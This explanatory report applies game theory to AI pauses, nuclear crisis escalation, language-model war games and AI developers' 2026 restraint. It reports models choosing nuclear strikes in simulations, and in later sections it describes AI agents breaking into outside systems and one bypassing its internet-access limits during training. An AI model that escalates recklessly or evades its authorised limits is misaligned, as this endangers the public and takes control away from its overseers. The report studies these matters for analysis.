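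Let m be the average number of discoveries a month that monitoring would produce if a country cheated. The chance of a discovery within w months is 1 − exp(−mw), which reaches 32% when mw is 0.383. Halving the window therefore doubles the m needed for that chance. Monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27m, and neither will accept a reduction of more than 1.5, which is what it gains from a joint pause (2.5) compared with a race (1.0). The shortest window in which both would accept enough monitoring for a 32% chance of discovery is 27 × 0.383/1.5 = 6.89 months.

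| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring cost to each country | Payoff after that cost | Better than racing (1.0)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | 0.70 | No |

The window falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9, and after that the agreement's drawbacks outweigh its benefits. Plan A's pause would last 60 months.

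If monitoring cost half as much, the shortest affordable window would be 3.45 months and cooperation would last until month 31.8. Gan's calculation stops there because a breakout that began later could not succeed before month 36, when the pause in the example is due to end. If monitoring cost twice as much, the countries could not afford an agreement. Cooperation would end at month 10.9 instead of month 18.9 if either the countries took two months to respond after discovering a breach or computing power doubled every three months instead of six. If the agreement also required both countries to do the same safety research, cooperation would last until month 25.5, because a safer pause is worth more to them.

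These results suggest limiting the growth of computing power as well as its use. If neither country could add chips during the pause, growth in computing power would not shrink the window. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten review include caps on chip production.

Monitoring matters even more between close rivals. A follower that is six months behind the leader but has as much computing power could catch up in 4.4 months. At the original monitoring cost, the two could not reach an agreement.

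### What the dates depend on

Gan calls the numbers illustrative. The six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time are the AI Futures Project's judgements, and no evidence supports the values placed on survival and control. The monitoring cost is also an assumption, and it largely determines the result. Gan keeps it constant, but better algorithms could raise it by making smaller sites dangerous, while better equipment could lower it. New security features take a long time to reach most chips, so they would help only if countries started developing them well before the pause.

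A 32% chance of discovery is enough to deter a country that calculates as the model assumes, but a country that cheated anyway would go undetected 68% of the time. A government that was unsure how its rival calculates might therefore find the deterrent too weak to rely on. Raising the chance of discovery to 90% at the start of the pause would reduce each country's payoff by about 5.2, more than three times what it gains from cooperating.

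Gan's model counts the resources spent on monitoring but not the exposure that Coe and Vaynman describe. If each country also lost 0.5 in security by opening its data centres, whether or not anyone cheated, the shortest affordable window would rise from 6.89 months to 10.3, and the agreement would end within six months. Gan also assumes that a successful breakout is irreversible. The model leaves out false alarms, which would make cooperation harder, and renegotiation, which could make it easier through repeated renewals.

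Gan also assumes that the follower has a fixed 12 months to respond to a breakout by the leader. If that window, too, shrinks as computing power grows, cooperation could end at month 12.4.

The model also counts a breakout as decisive once the follower overtakes the paused leader. In Gan's simulation, however, a leader that waited the full 36 months would still be the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, because its research is much faster once it restarts. If all that matters is who builds such AI first, the follower's breakout would not be decisive. Gan's result applies if a temporary lead is also valuable, for instance because the follower could use it to attack.

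The threat to resume development may not be credible either. The payoffs are based on a 40% chance of catastrophe in a race, but the scenario behind the rest of Gan's model implies 80%. At 80%, a leader that discovered a breach would do better to stay paused than to race, and a follower that knew this would have no reason to fear discovery. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous, so the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months, but monitoring remains affordable only until month 10.4. A leader might also be able to sabotage the secret project, but Gan's game allows it only to restart or wait.

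## Does AI make a crisis more likely to escalate?

A government that finds a secret breach, or thinks it has found one, may soon be in a crisis with a nuclear-armed rival. AI could make that crisis more dangerous by leaving leaders less time to decide, making them doubt that their nuclear forces would survive an attack, or giving them advice that favours force. Most experiments concern advice, because researchers can have language models play war games.

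### Less time to decide

Hypersonic missiles, stealthy cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones shorten the time a country has to respond to a first strike, as Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) explain in *Out of the Loop Again*. An enemy that uses AI to plan its attacks would shorten that time further. With less time, leaders have fewer chances to discover that a warning is false.

Suppose a government can run two independent checks, one after the other, and each takes four minutes and catches 90% of false alarms. If it has ten minutes, it can run both, and one false alarm in 100 gets through. If it has only five, it can run just one check, and one in ten gets through.

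AI could also restore the lost time. If software halves the time each check takes, both fit into five minutes again. But the second check adds little if both rely on the same model. A government might also act sooner instead of using the saved time for more checks.

A few people would go further and automate the response. Lowther and McGiffin argued in 2019 that the United States might need an AI-based system to keep its deterrent believable. With such a system, an enemy would gain nothing by striking too fast for people to react. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, cites experimental work by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that automated nuclear threats may be more credible because they reduce human control. This is Schelling's logic of commitment, and its drawback is that a government that can't hold back its response also can't correct a false alarm.

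Opponents of automation point to VRYAN, a Soviet computer program that estimated the risk of an American first strike. If agents mostly send such a program alarming reports, it will show a growing danger whatever the enemy is doing.

### Doubts about retaliation

The ability to retaliate deters an attack only if the enemy believes in it. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green warn in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) that reliable tracking could make states less confident that their mobile missiles would survive an attack. A cyberattack on command systems could have a similar effect, since a hidden submarine can't retaliate if its orders never arrive.

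Submarines are harder to track than missile launchers on land. Horowitz and colleagues explain that the hunter must keep sensors where the submarine is likely to be, share the data quickly, direct the search, and be confident that an underwater contact is a missile submarine. Suppose AI raises the chance of success at each step to 90%. The chance of finding one submarine is then 0.9⁴, or about 66%. If the searches are independent, the chance of finding five at once is only 12%, so at least one would probably survive.

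The defender can use AI too, for example to plan routes that avoid sensors or to find flaws in its command network before an enemy does. Even so, a modest loss of confidence can matter in a severe crisis. In the first section's game about firing nuclear weapons, a state that fires alone loses 2 because its victim always retaliates. Suppose instead that retaliation follows with probability r, so the state expects to lose 2r. As before, it loses 4 if both sides fire and 5 if it holds its fire while the other attacks. If it puts the chance of an attack at w, holding costs 5w on average and firing costs 2r(1 − w) + 4w. Firing is the smaller loss if

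w > 2r/(1 + 2r).

| Expected chance of retaliation (r) | Firing is better if the chance of an attack is above |
|---|---|
| 100% | 67% |
| 90% | 64% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 20% | 29% |
| 5% | 9% |

A government that puts the chance of an attack at 65% should hold its fire if retaliation is certain, because it expects to lose 3.25 by holding and 3.30 by firing. If the chance of retaliation falls to 90%, the expected loss from firing drops to 3.23, and firing becomes the better choice. A government that puts the chance of an attack at 10% should hold its fire until the chance of retaliation falls below about 6%. Small doubts about retaliation are therefore most dangerous when a government already expects war.

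These doubts can cause a war even if they are unfounded. Suppose state A wrongly believes its new software can find all of state B's submarines. B knows its submarines are safe, but it also knows what A believes, so it raises its estimate of the chance that A will attack from 50% to 70%. That is above the 67% threshold, so B now does better to fire first, even though it is certain that A would retaliate. B could try to correct A's belief, but proving that its submarines are safe might reveal how they hide.

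Better surveillance can also make a crisis less likely to escalate. If B can see that A's forces are not preparing to attack, it may lower its estimate of the chance of an attack to 10% and hold its fire. The same satellites and software may therefore calm a crisis when they are used to check for attack preparations, but worsen it when they are used to find the weapons a country would retaliate with.

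### Early war games with language models

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had language models run eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days. In each game, one model controlled all eight countries and chose among 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack. They tested five models, running ten games per model in each of three scenarios, which began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no incident.

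All five models built up their countries' armed forces, even in the neutral scenario. GPT-4-Base, which had no safety training, made nuclear attacks in 7% of its actions in that scenario. It once justified a nuclear attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it." GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat made nuclear attacks in about 0.2% of their actions in the neutral scenario, and GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 made none.

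Developers replaced these models long ago, so the percentages are weak evidence of how today's models would behave. The comparison with GPT-4-Base is still useful because people can undo safety training in models they are able to modify.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. A new American weapon had misfired in automatic mode and caused Chinese casualties. The models and the experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. On the others, the models' choices depended partly on which model the researchers used. The models' aggressiveness also changed when the researchers asked them to simulate a discussion among the players instead of deciding directly.

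A December 2023 game about Taiwan had a different result. According to the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), a human team and an AI team each advised the American side while people played China. The institute's *NSI Cyber and Tech Center Publishes New Report* (2024) says the human team was consistently more aggressive. China backed down when the human team advised the Americans and invaded when the AI team did. This was a single game, but it illustrates that cautious advice can also lead to war if an enemy takes the caution for weakness.

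### Payne's nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested newer models in longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and chose what they would actually do, without seeing the other's choice. Their 30 options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

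| Model | Games with tactical nuclear use | Games with a threat of all-out attack | Games with an all-out attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets in a limited area. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and attacks. Eight of the options were concessions of some kind, and no model ever chose one.

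GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with a deadline. Against other models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. Its median peak on Payne's scale, where 450 marks the first tactical use and 1,000 an all-out attack, was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference. But a test without deadlines would have given a poor idea of how the model behaved with them.

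Payne also gave each nuclear-level action a 5 to 15% chance of accidentally becoming a more severe one, and told only the side that acted when this happened. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out attacks were accidents of this kind, after it had chosen a final warning in one game and a wider nuclear campaign in the other. Gemini's all-out attack was deliberate. Payne set the accident rate himself, so the games don't show how often real accidents would happen, but they do show that once a player has escalated this far, a single accident can lead to an all-out attack.

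The game's rules partly explain the results. The side that took the more severe action gained territory in proportion to the difference in severity, and a side with enough territory won the game. An all-out attack counted as mutual destruction only if both sides launched one on the same turn, so a player could win by launching alone. A model that escalated may simply have been playing to win, whereas a real leader would face the consequences, possibly including death.

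War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* criticises commentators who read Payne's study as proof that AI will make military crises more dangerous. It argues that such games provide data about language models, not about the people who would make the decisions. That is right, and Payne also says that researchers must compare the models with human reasoning before using them to study real crises. But the results still matter to an army that plans to ask such a model for advice.

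### Asking the same question again

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested models with single questions instead of games. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, half of them about crises and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied which country the model was advising and added sentences to some versions, which produced 9,514 prompts. They gave each prompt to eight models, five times per model, and collected about 380,000 answers.

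In the crisis scenarios, each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers. Threats were much more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model. Payne found nuclear use in 95% of his games, partly because each game contained many decisions, about 31 on average across both sides. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, 47% of games would include at least one use. That is about half of Payne's figure, so the rules and the build-up of tension over many turns probably matter too.

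The answers also varied from run to run. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the crisis prompts. On 24%, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. DeepSeek-V3.2 did so on 42%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most consistent model in these scenarios, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

Models chose a nuclear threat or attack in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and about 10% when advising the United States. Adding sentences that said the state's survival was at risk and raised the possibility of a nuclear strike had a smaller effect, increasing the rate by at most 8 percentage points. Some of the difference between countries may be reasonable, since their nuclear policies differ. In a quarter of the answers for China that the researchers read closely, the models mentioned the country's promise not to use nuclear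 weapons first.

In the arms control scenarios, GLM-4.7 and Gemini refused to cooperate about 70% of the time. That figure may exaggerate their hostility, because the only options were to cooperate or refuse. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of these questions, the eight models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, and in all 14 they proposed cooperating if certain conditions were met.

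*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) found that the language of a prompt could matter much more than the sentences Jensen and colleagues added. Nine models advised a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a game against an enemy that had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. Touchent ran each version 30 times. The table shows how often three of the models launched a nuclear attack.

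| Model and situation | English | Japanese | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, neither side ahead | 93% | 17% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, already winning | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1, already winning | 53% | 13% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, already winning | 100% | 97% | 100% |

Touchent then told Claude Sonnet 4.6 which language to reason in. When the model was already winning and the prompt was in English, it launched in 93% of runs if it reasoned in English and 37% if it reasoned in Japanese. Translation of the prompt can't explain that difference, because only the instruction changed. But adding the instruction to reason in English had itself raised the rate from 40% to 93%.

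The game doesn't test deterrence, because launching carried no risk. Touchent also told the models in the prompt that their leaders expected to win and that the task was an academic simulation. He chose this framing because several models refused to answer when he asked directly about a nuclear strike. In a real headquarters, a model might be most likely to refuse, unless the army had trained it not to.

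### Standard games in realistic settings

Researchers can also use the games described in this report to test whether models choose to cooperate. In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) started with 1,612 entries in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of dangers from AI. They used GPT-5.1 to pick out the 604 that involved a strategic choice by several parties and to match each with one or more of six standard games. GPT-5.1 then wrote a scenario and payoffs for each match and checked whether the result was realistic and had the structure of the intended game. This left 1,535 scenarios. Two people classified a sample of 30 from the text alone and agreed with each other on 26.

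Cobben and colleagues gave the scenarios to 15 models, with the same model playing both sides. Overall, the models reached the outcome with the highest total payoff 61% of the time. In the next table, that outcome is usually joint restraint.

| Game | Average | Highest model | Lowest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 47% | 98% (Claude 4.5 Opus) | 2% (Grok 4.1 Fast) |
| Stag hunt | 57% | 85% (Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3 8B) | 20% (Grok 4.1 Fast) |
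| Chicken | 77% | 92% (Claude 4.5 Opus) | 36% (Qwen3 8B) |

In the stag hunt, GPT-5.2 reached joint restraint in only 31% of cases. This is a reason to doubt that states will hold back once they see that a race is bad for both.

In one prisoner's dilemma, an AI model advises the defence minister of a medium-sized state that has prototype drones able to find and kill people without human confirmation. The minister and a rival each choose between committing to verifiable limits and deploying such drones quickly. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended deploying quickly, and Claude 4.5 Opus recommended limits.

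Claude's answer counts as better because Cobben and colleagues add up both sides' payoffs. For the minister, however, accelerating is the dominant strategy. If Claude advised the minister and Grok advised the rival, the minister would get the worst outcome. When Cobben and colleagues paired different models, results were 6 percentage points worse on average, and the most cooperative models bore most of the loss. The limits in the scenario are also described as verifiable, yet the rival can "quietly accelerate". A real minister would first want to know how quickly inspectors could detect that.

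The wording of the scenarios also affected the models' choices. Adding numerical payoffs made the best joint outcome 10.6 percentage points less common in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken. Given only the payoffs, the models defected in the prisoner's dilemma about 91% of the time. A staff officer who presented a crisis as a table of payoffs could therefore get more aggressive advice than one who described it in words.

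Telling six of the models that a trusted mediator had advised both players raised the share of best joint outcomes from 62% to 93%. But reassurance sometimes backfired. When Cobben and colleagues let players in the game of chicken exchange messages first, the share of games in which neither gave way rose from 6% to 26%, and with contracts it rose to 38%. Models that learned the other side would swerve often drove straight. This is a problem for crisis hotlines, because a government that promises to back down may encourage its rival to push harder.

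### From a test to a real crisis

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will control decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues, and the United States and China affirmed this together in 2024. Leaders could keep that promise and still rely on a model's advice. The tests give limited evidence about such advice because they use researchers' prompts, while an army's system would have its own instructions, secret documents and possibly extra training.

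Models in a test also have nothing at stake. Payne suggests that fear helped Kennedy and Khrushchev avoid war in 1962, and that a model without fear may not share the human reluctance to use nuclear weapons. But Jensen and colleagues' models almost always avoided nuclear use without fear, so training can evidently produce some of the same restraint. It is less certain how well that restraint holds when the deadline, language or format changes.

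The effect of advice also depends on what leaders would do without it. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat in 20% of crises, and a leader follows its advice half the time and otherwise decides alone. The advice raises the leader's rate of nuclear threats to 12.5% if it would have been 5% without the model, but lowers it to 30% if it would have been 40%. Jensen and colleagues did not test human experts on their scenarios, so we can't tell from their results which case is more realistic.

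When a model's advice changes each time it is asked the same question, the people who use it have more influence over the outcome. An officer who wants to threaten a nuclear attack can repeat the question until the model produces that advice, then present it to a president as the computer's recommendation. A more careful officer could ask five times and treat any disagreement among the answers as a reason to doubt all five.

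A rival would not know which kind of officer or which model it faced. Fujimoto and Benz consider two states that sign an arms control agreement while each consults its own AI. They say that nobody can yet verify that an advanced model won't make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. Armies could at least test how a model's advice changes officers' decisions, by giving the same simulated crisis and deadline to officers with and without that advice.

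## Have AI developers held back?

A company has to agree to supply an AI system before an army can use it for advice. A developer can hold back by forbidding certain military uses or by slowing work on systems it considers dangerous. American companies did both in 2026, so we can compare their choices with game theory's predictions.

### The two uses that Anthropic refused

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic let the Pentagon use it to analyse foreign intelligence, develop weapons and carry out offensive cyber operations, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic prohibited its use for lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see directly how the Pentagon used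 Claude, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on autonomous killing and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI allows new kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address.

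The Pentagon's main argument was about who should decide. The America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in court, holds that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public. Its statement *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* adds that a supplier able to withhold an important technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said Anthropic had told him that officers would have to call the company in real time to request an exception. An officer facing an incoming attack might not have time to call.

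American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026, and an argument about Claude's part in the operation worsened relations between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Semana's *Confirman que Estados Unidos usó inteligencia artificial para capturar a Nicolás Maduro* reports that two people told Axios the forces had used Claude, but Axios could not establish what it did. An Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, and press reports in the court record identify that operation as Maduro's capture. Michael wrote that the question made officials doubt whether the software would keep working. ENTER.CO's *Claude y la captura de Maduro* reports that one official called the episode close to a disaster, while Amodei called it a misunderstanding. Amodei had also assured the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to this use of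 Claude.

### A threat that would hurt both sides

On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for companies tied to foreign adversaries. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions, which would imply that Claude was essential rather than a danger to national security.

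Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. In March Hegseth formally designated the company under two laws.

By Schelling's test, Hegseth's first threat was hard to believe, because if he carried it out the Pentagon would lose a product whose "exquisite capabilities" he had just praised. But the Pentagon's other AI suppliers were watching. Suppose that losing Claude does the Pentagon 2 units of harm, and that a refusal by any of four other suppliers would do 3. Punishing Anthropic is then worthwhile if it lowers each supplier's chance of refusing by more than about 17 percentage points, since 4 × 3 × 0.17 is slightly above 2.

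Judge Rita Lin, who heard Anthropic's case in San Francisco, concluded that the government had wanted to make a public example of the company, and she treated this as evidence of unlawful retaliation. Making an example of someone is also the usual reason a player in a repeated game carries out a threat when doing so hurts that player too.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court.

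| | San Francisco, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| **Whose conduct the law covers** | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| **Does the supplier need a bad motive?** | Yes | No |
| **Did the government retaliate for Anthropic's speech?** | Yes | No |
| **Result** | Lin struck down the designation | The judges upheld the designation, 2–1 |

Lin found that the government had little evidence for its fears. Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a version of Claude once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government had largely dropped its claim that it could. Officials also kept dealing with Anthropic after calling it a threat. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal, and other agencies later discussed using Mythos, Anthropic's new model. Lin ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's rights to free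 speech and due process.

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the Washington decision, and Judge Neomi Rao joined him. They accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that its motives did not matter under the broader of the two laws. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), they reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon cannot use old versions for ever. They also thought that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for campaigning for AI regulation.

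Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She noted that the law lists "manipulation" alongside acts such as sabotage, and concluded that the term covers deceit but not a supplier openly stating its limits.

Katsas was right that the Pentagon depends on future versions of Claude as well as the one it has installed. But Lin found that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before approving it, which partly addresses his concern. Testers would probably notice if Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse a common military task, but they could miss a refusal that occurs only in rare circumstances, just as peacetime tests could miss a hidden fault.

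The two rulings leave a narrower ban than Trump's original one. The Pentagon can remove Claude and forbid contractors to use it in work for the department, but the Washington decision does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government, according to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch.

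Also on 20 November, Michael said on television that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk. He complained that its terms ruled out weapons development and software for managing battles, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). This seems to conflict with the court record, in which Anthropic permitted weapons development. Michael may have meant Anthropic's stricter terms for ordinary commercial customers, who could include some military contractors.

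### What the Pentagon asks of other suppliers

In January, Hegseth had ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services. The next table compares that clause with the terms Anthropic was willing to accept.

| | Anthropic's terms | "Any lawful use" |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intelligence analysis, cyber operations | Allowed | Allowed if lawful |
| Lethal autonomous warfare | Forbidden | Allowed if lawful |
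| Mass surveillance of Americans | Forbidden | Allowed if lawful |
| Who grants exceptions | Anthropic, by Michael's account | Nobody needs to |

The clause rules out only what the law forbids, and no treaty specifically bans autonomous weapons. The Geneva conference in November left open whether one ever will. If the United States joined such a treaty, the clause would exclude those weapons from every contract, without any company having to refuse.

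OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, within hours of the break with Anthropic. The agreement reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff. In principle, such a layer could block uses that Anthropic's contract could only forbid, provided the software can detect what a request is for. But a targeting system can break a large task into small requests that each look harmless. The protection also depends on whether the Pentagon can demand that OpenAI remove the layer when it blocks something lawful.

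Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. American forces had used xAI's Grok in the strikes on Iran, and Google also had a Pentagon contract.

### What one refusal can prevent

When several companies sell similar products, one company's refusal prevents a military use only if all the others refuse too. Suppose a contract is worth 1 to a company, and its leaders would pay 3 to keep the military from using AI in a certain way, whoever supplies it. They should refuse if they think there is more than a one-in-three chance that every other company will refuse. If there are four other companies and they decide independently, each would have to be at least 76% likely to refuse for the chance to be that high.

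If the government also punishes a company that refuses, lowering its payoff by 1, refusing is the better choice only if the chance that all the others refuse is above two-thirds. Each must then be more than 90% likely to refuse. If the punishment lowers the payoff by 2 or more, refusing is never better. Henderson saw this danger in the Washington decision. She thought Anthropic's replacement would have to choose between accepting the government's demands and being designated itself.

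Anthropic refused even though Hegseth had just told it that others would not, so it can't have expected to keep AI out of autonomous weapons by withholding Claude. In this example, its decision makes sense only if supplying Claude for those uses would itself have damaged its reputation, upset its staff or troubled its leaders' consciences. Such harm is like the cost h in the section on arms control, which a state incurs when it uses a weapon that people find horrible.

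That cost must have seemed large. Anthropic's main Pentagon agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years, and the company estimated that the government's measures together could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Anthropic may also have expected the courts to limit the punishment, as Lin later did. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, so the dispute had not driven investors away.

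The military spent months replacing Claude because of the refusal. By November, Michael said the Pentagon was no longer using Claude for "war activities". But there is no public sign that changing suppliers left the Pentagon unable to use AI for either of the disputed purposes. The refusal mostly affected which company's software the Pentagon used and how soon it could switch.

Anthropic's refusal may have mattered more as an example to others. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. If enough employees threatened to leave over the kind of work Anthropic refused, their employers would also have more reason to refuse it, but the Pentagon's punishment of Anthropic gives them a reason to accept it.

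### Pauses after accidents

Companies also slowed some of their own development in 2026. In August, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI said it had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial, error and reward. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced a halt to outside cyber evaluations and a several-week pause in some riskier kinds of training.

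OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in training got around limits on its internet access. The company stopped that training run and said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved software tools, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). These steps did not hold the company back for long, as AISI had tested the newer GPT-6.2 Astra by 1 December.

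OpenAI and Anthropic stopped work without waiting for their rivals to do the same. A company whose agents attack a stranger's computers bears much of the harm itself, through lawsuits, lost customers and investigations, so it has a reason to pause alone. The racing argument is about dangers that fall on everyone, whichever company causes them, so these pauses don't contradict it.

Suppose a company would lose ground worth 1 unit by pausing for two weeks, and carrying on brings a 10% chance of another accident. If the company would lose 20 units in an accident, pausing avoids an expected loss of 2 units, so it should pause whatever its rivals do. If outsiders bore most of the damage and the company lost only 5 units, pausing would avoid an expected loss of 0.5 units, so it should carry on. This example is a small-scale version of Tan's case for liability.

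A self-interested company could therefore make such pauses in a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt or a market with no race. The pauses show that competition has not made OpenAI and Anthropic ignore accidents that hurt the companies themselves. But they are little evidence of what either company would do if the danger fell mainly on the public, or if a pause lasted long enough for the company to lose its lead.

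### Pledges that depend on rivals

A new version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, took effect on 24 February, the day of Hegseth's ultimatum. Anthropic had previously promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer do so without a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic loosened this commitment in the same week that it risked billions of dollars to keep its limits on how the Pentagon used Claude.

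Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts this change well, since the leader in it takes more risks as its rivals get closer.

A pledge to pause only while ahead works badly if every company makes it. Suppose two companies each pledge to pause only while they are more than three months ahead. If the gap is one month, neither pauses. If the gap is four months, the leader pauses for about a month, until its rival has closed the gap to three. If each company instead promised to pause for as long as the other did, both could stop at any gap, provided each could see that the other had stopped.

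Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, moved towards this second kind of pledge. He proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first of these without waiting for others. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

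Promising to admit evaluators resembles the opening move of tit for tat and follows Jervis's advice to proceed in small steps. But admitting evaluators does not require a company to slow down, so each could make the promise without giving up much of its competitive position. Slowing down would be a harder second step. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although he said Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026).

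Evaluators could make a joint pause easier. A company considering one needs to know whether its rivals have stopped, and an evaluator inside a rival's offices could find out much sooner than a competitor outside. The evaluators would have to tell the other companies what they saw, or at least confirm that the pause was still in force.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". Four days earlier, his administration had won the right to keep punishing one of these companies for the limits it set on its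 product.

Like the unwritten promise between Trump and Xi, the accord changes a company's choice only if a breach is likely enough to be caught and the penalty is large enough. Auditors could make detection more likely. But if a company gains 1 from a breach and the only penalty is embarrassment, a loss of 0.5, it would breach the accord even if auditors were certain to catch it. The accord would deter more breaches if auditors published their findings and customers, insurers or courts acted on them.

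A company's signature is also weak evidence of its intentions, because a company that planned to cut corners had as much reason to sign as a careful one. No Chinese company signed, so an American developer that fears being overtaken by a Chinese rival gets no reassurance from the accord.

### Unilateral, conditional and imposed restraint

Restraint is unilateral if a company holds back regardless of what its rivals do, conditional if it depends on their conduct or on the company having a lead, and imposed if someone else makes the company hold back.

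| Act | Kind of restraint | Do the game models predict it? | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic refuses two military uses | Unilateral | No, if preventing the uses was the only aim | Conscience, reputation, staff, doubts about reliability |
| OpenAI and Anthropic pause some work | Unilateral | Yes, if accidents mainly hurt the company | Liability, reputation, loss of control over its own agents |
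| Anthropic ties pauses to its lead | Conditional | Yes | Investors, pressure to release products |
| Altman matches Amodei's pledge | Conditional | Yes, as a cheap first step | Reputation, hope of avoiding stricter laws |
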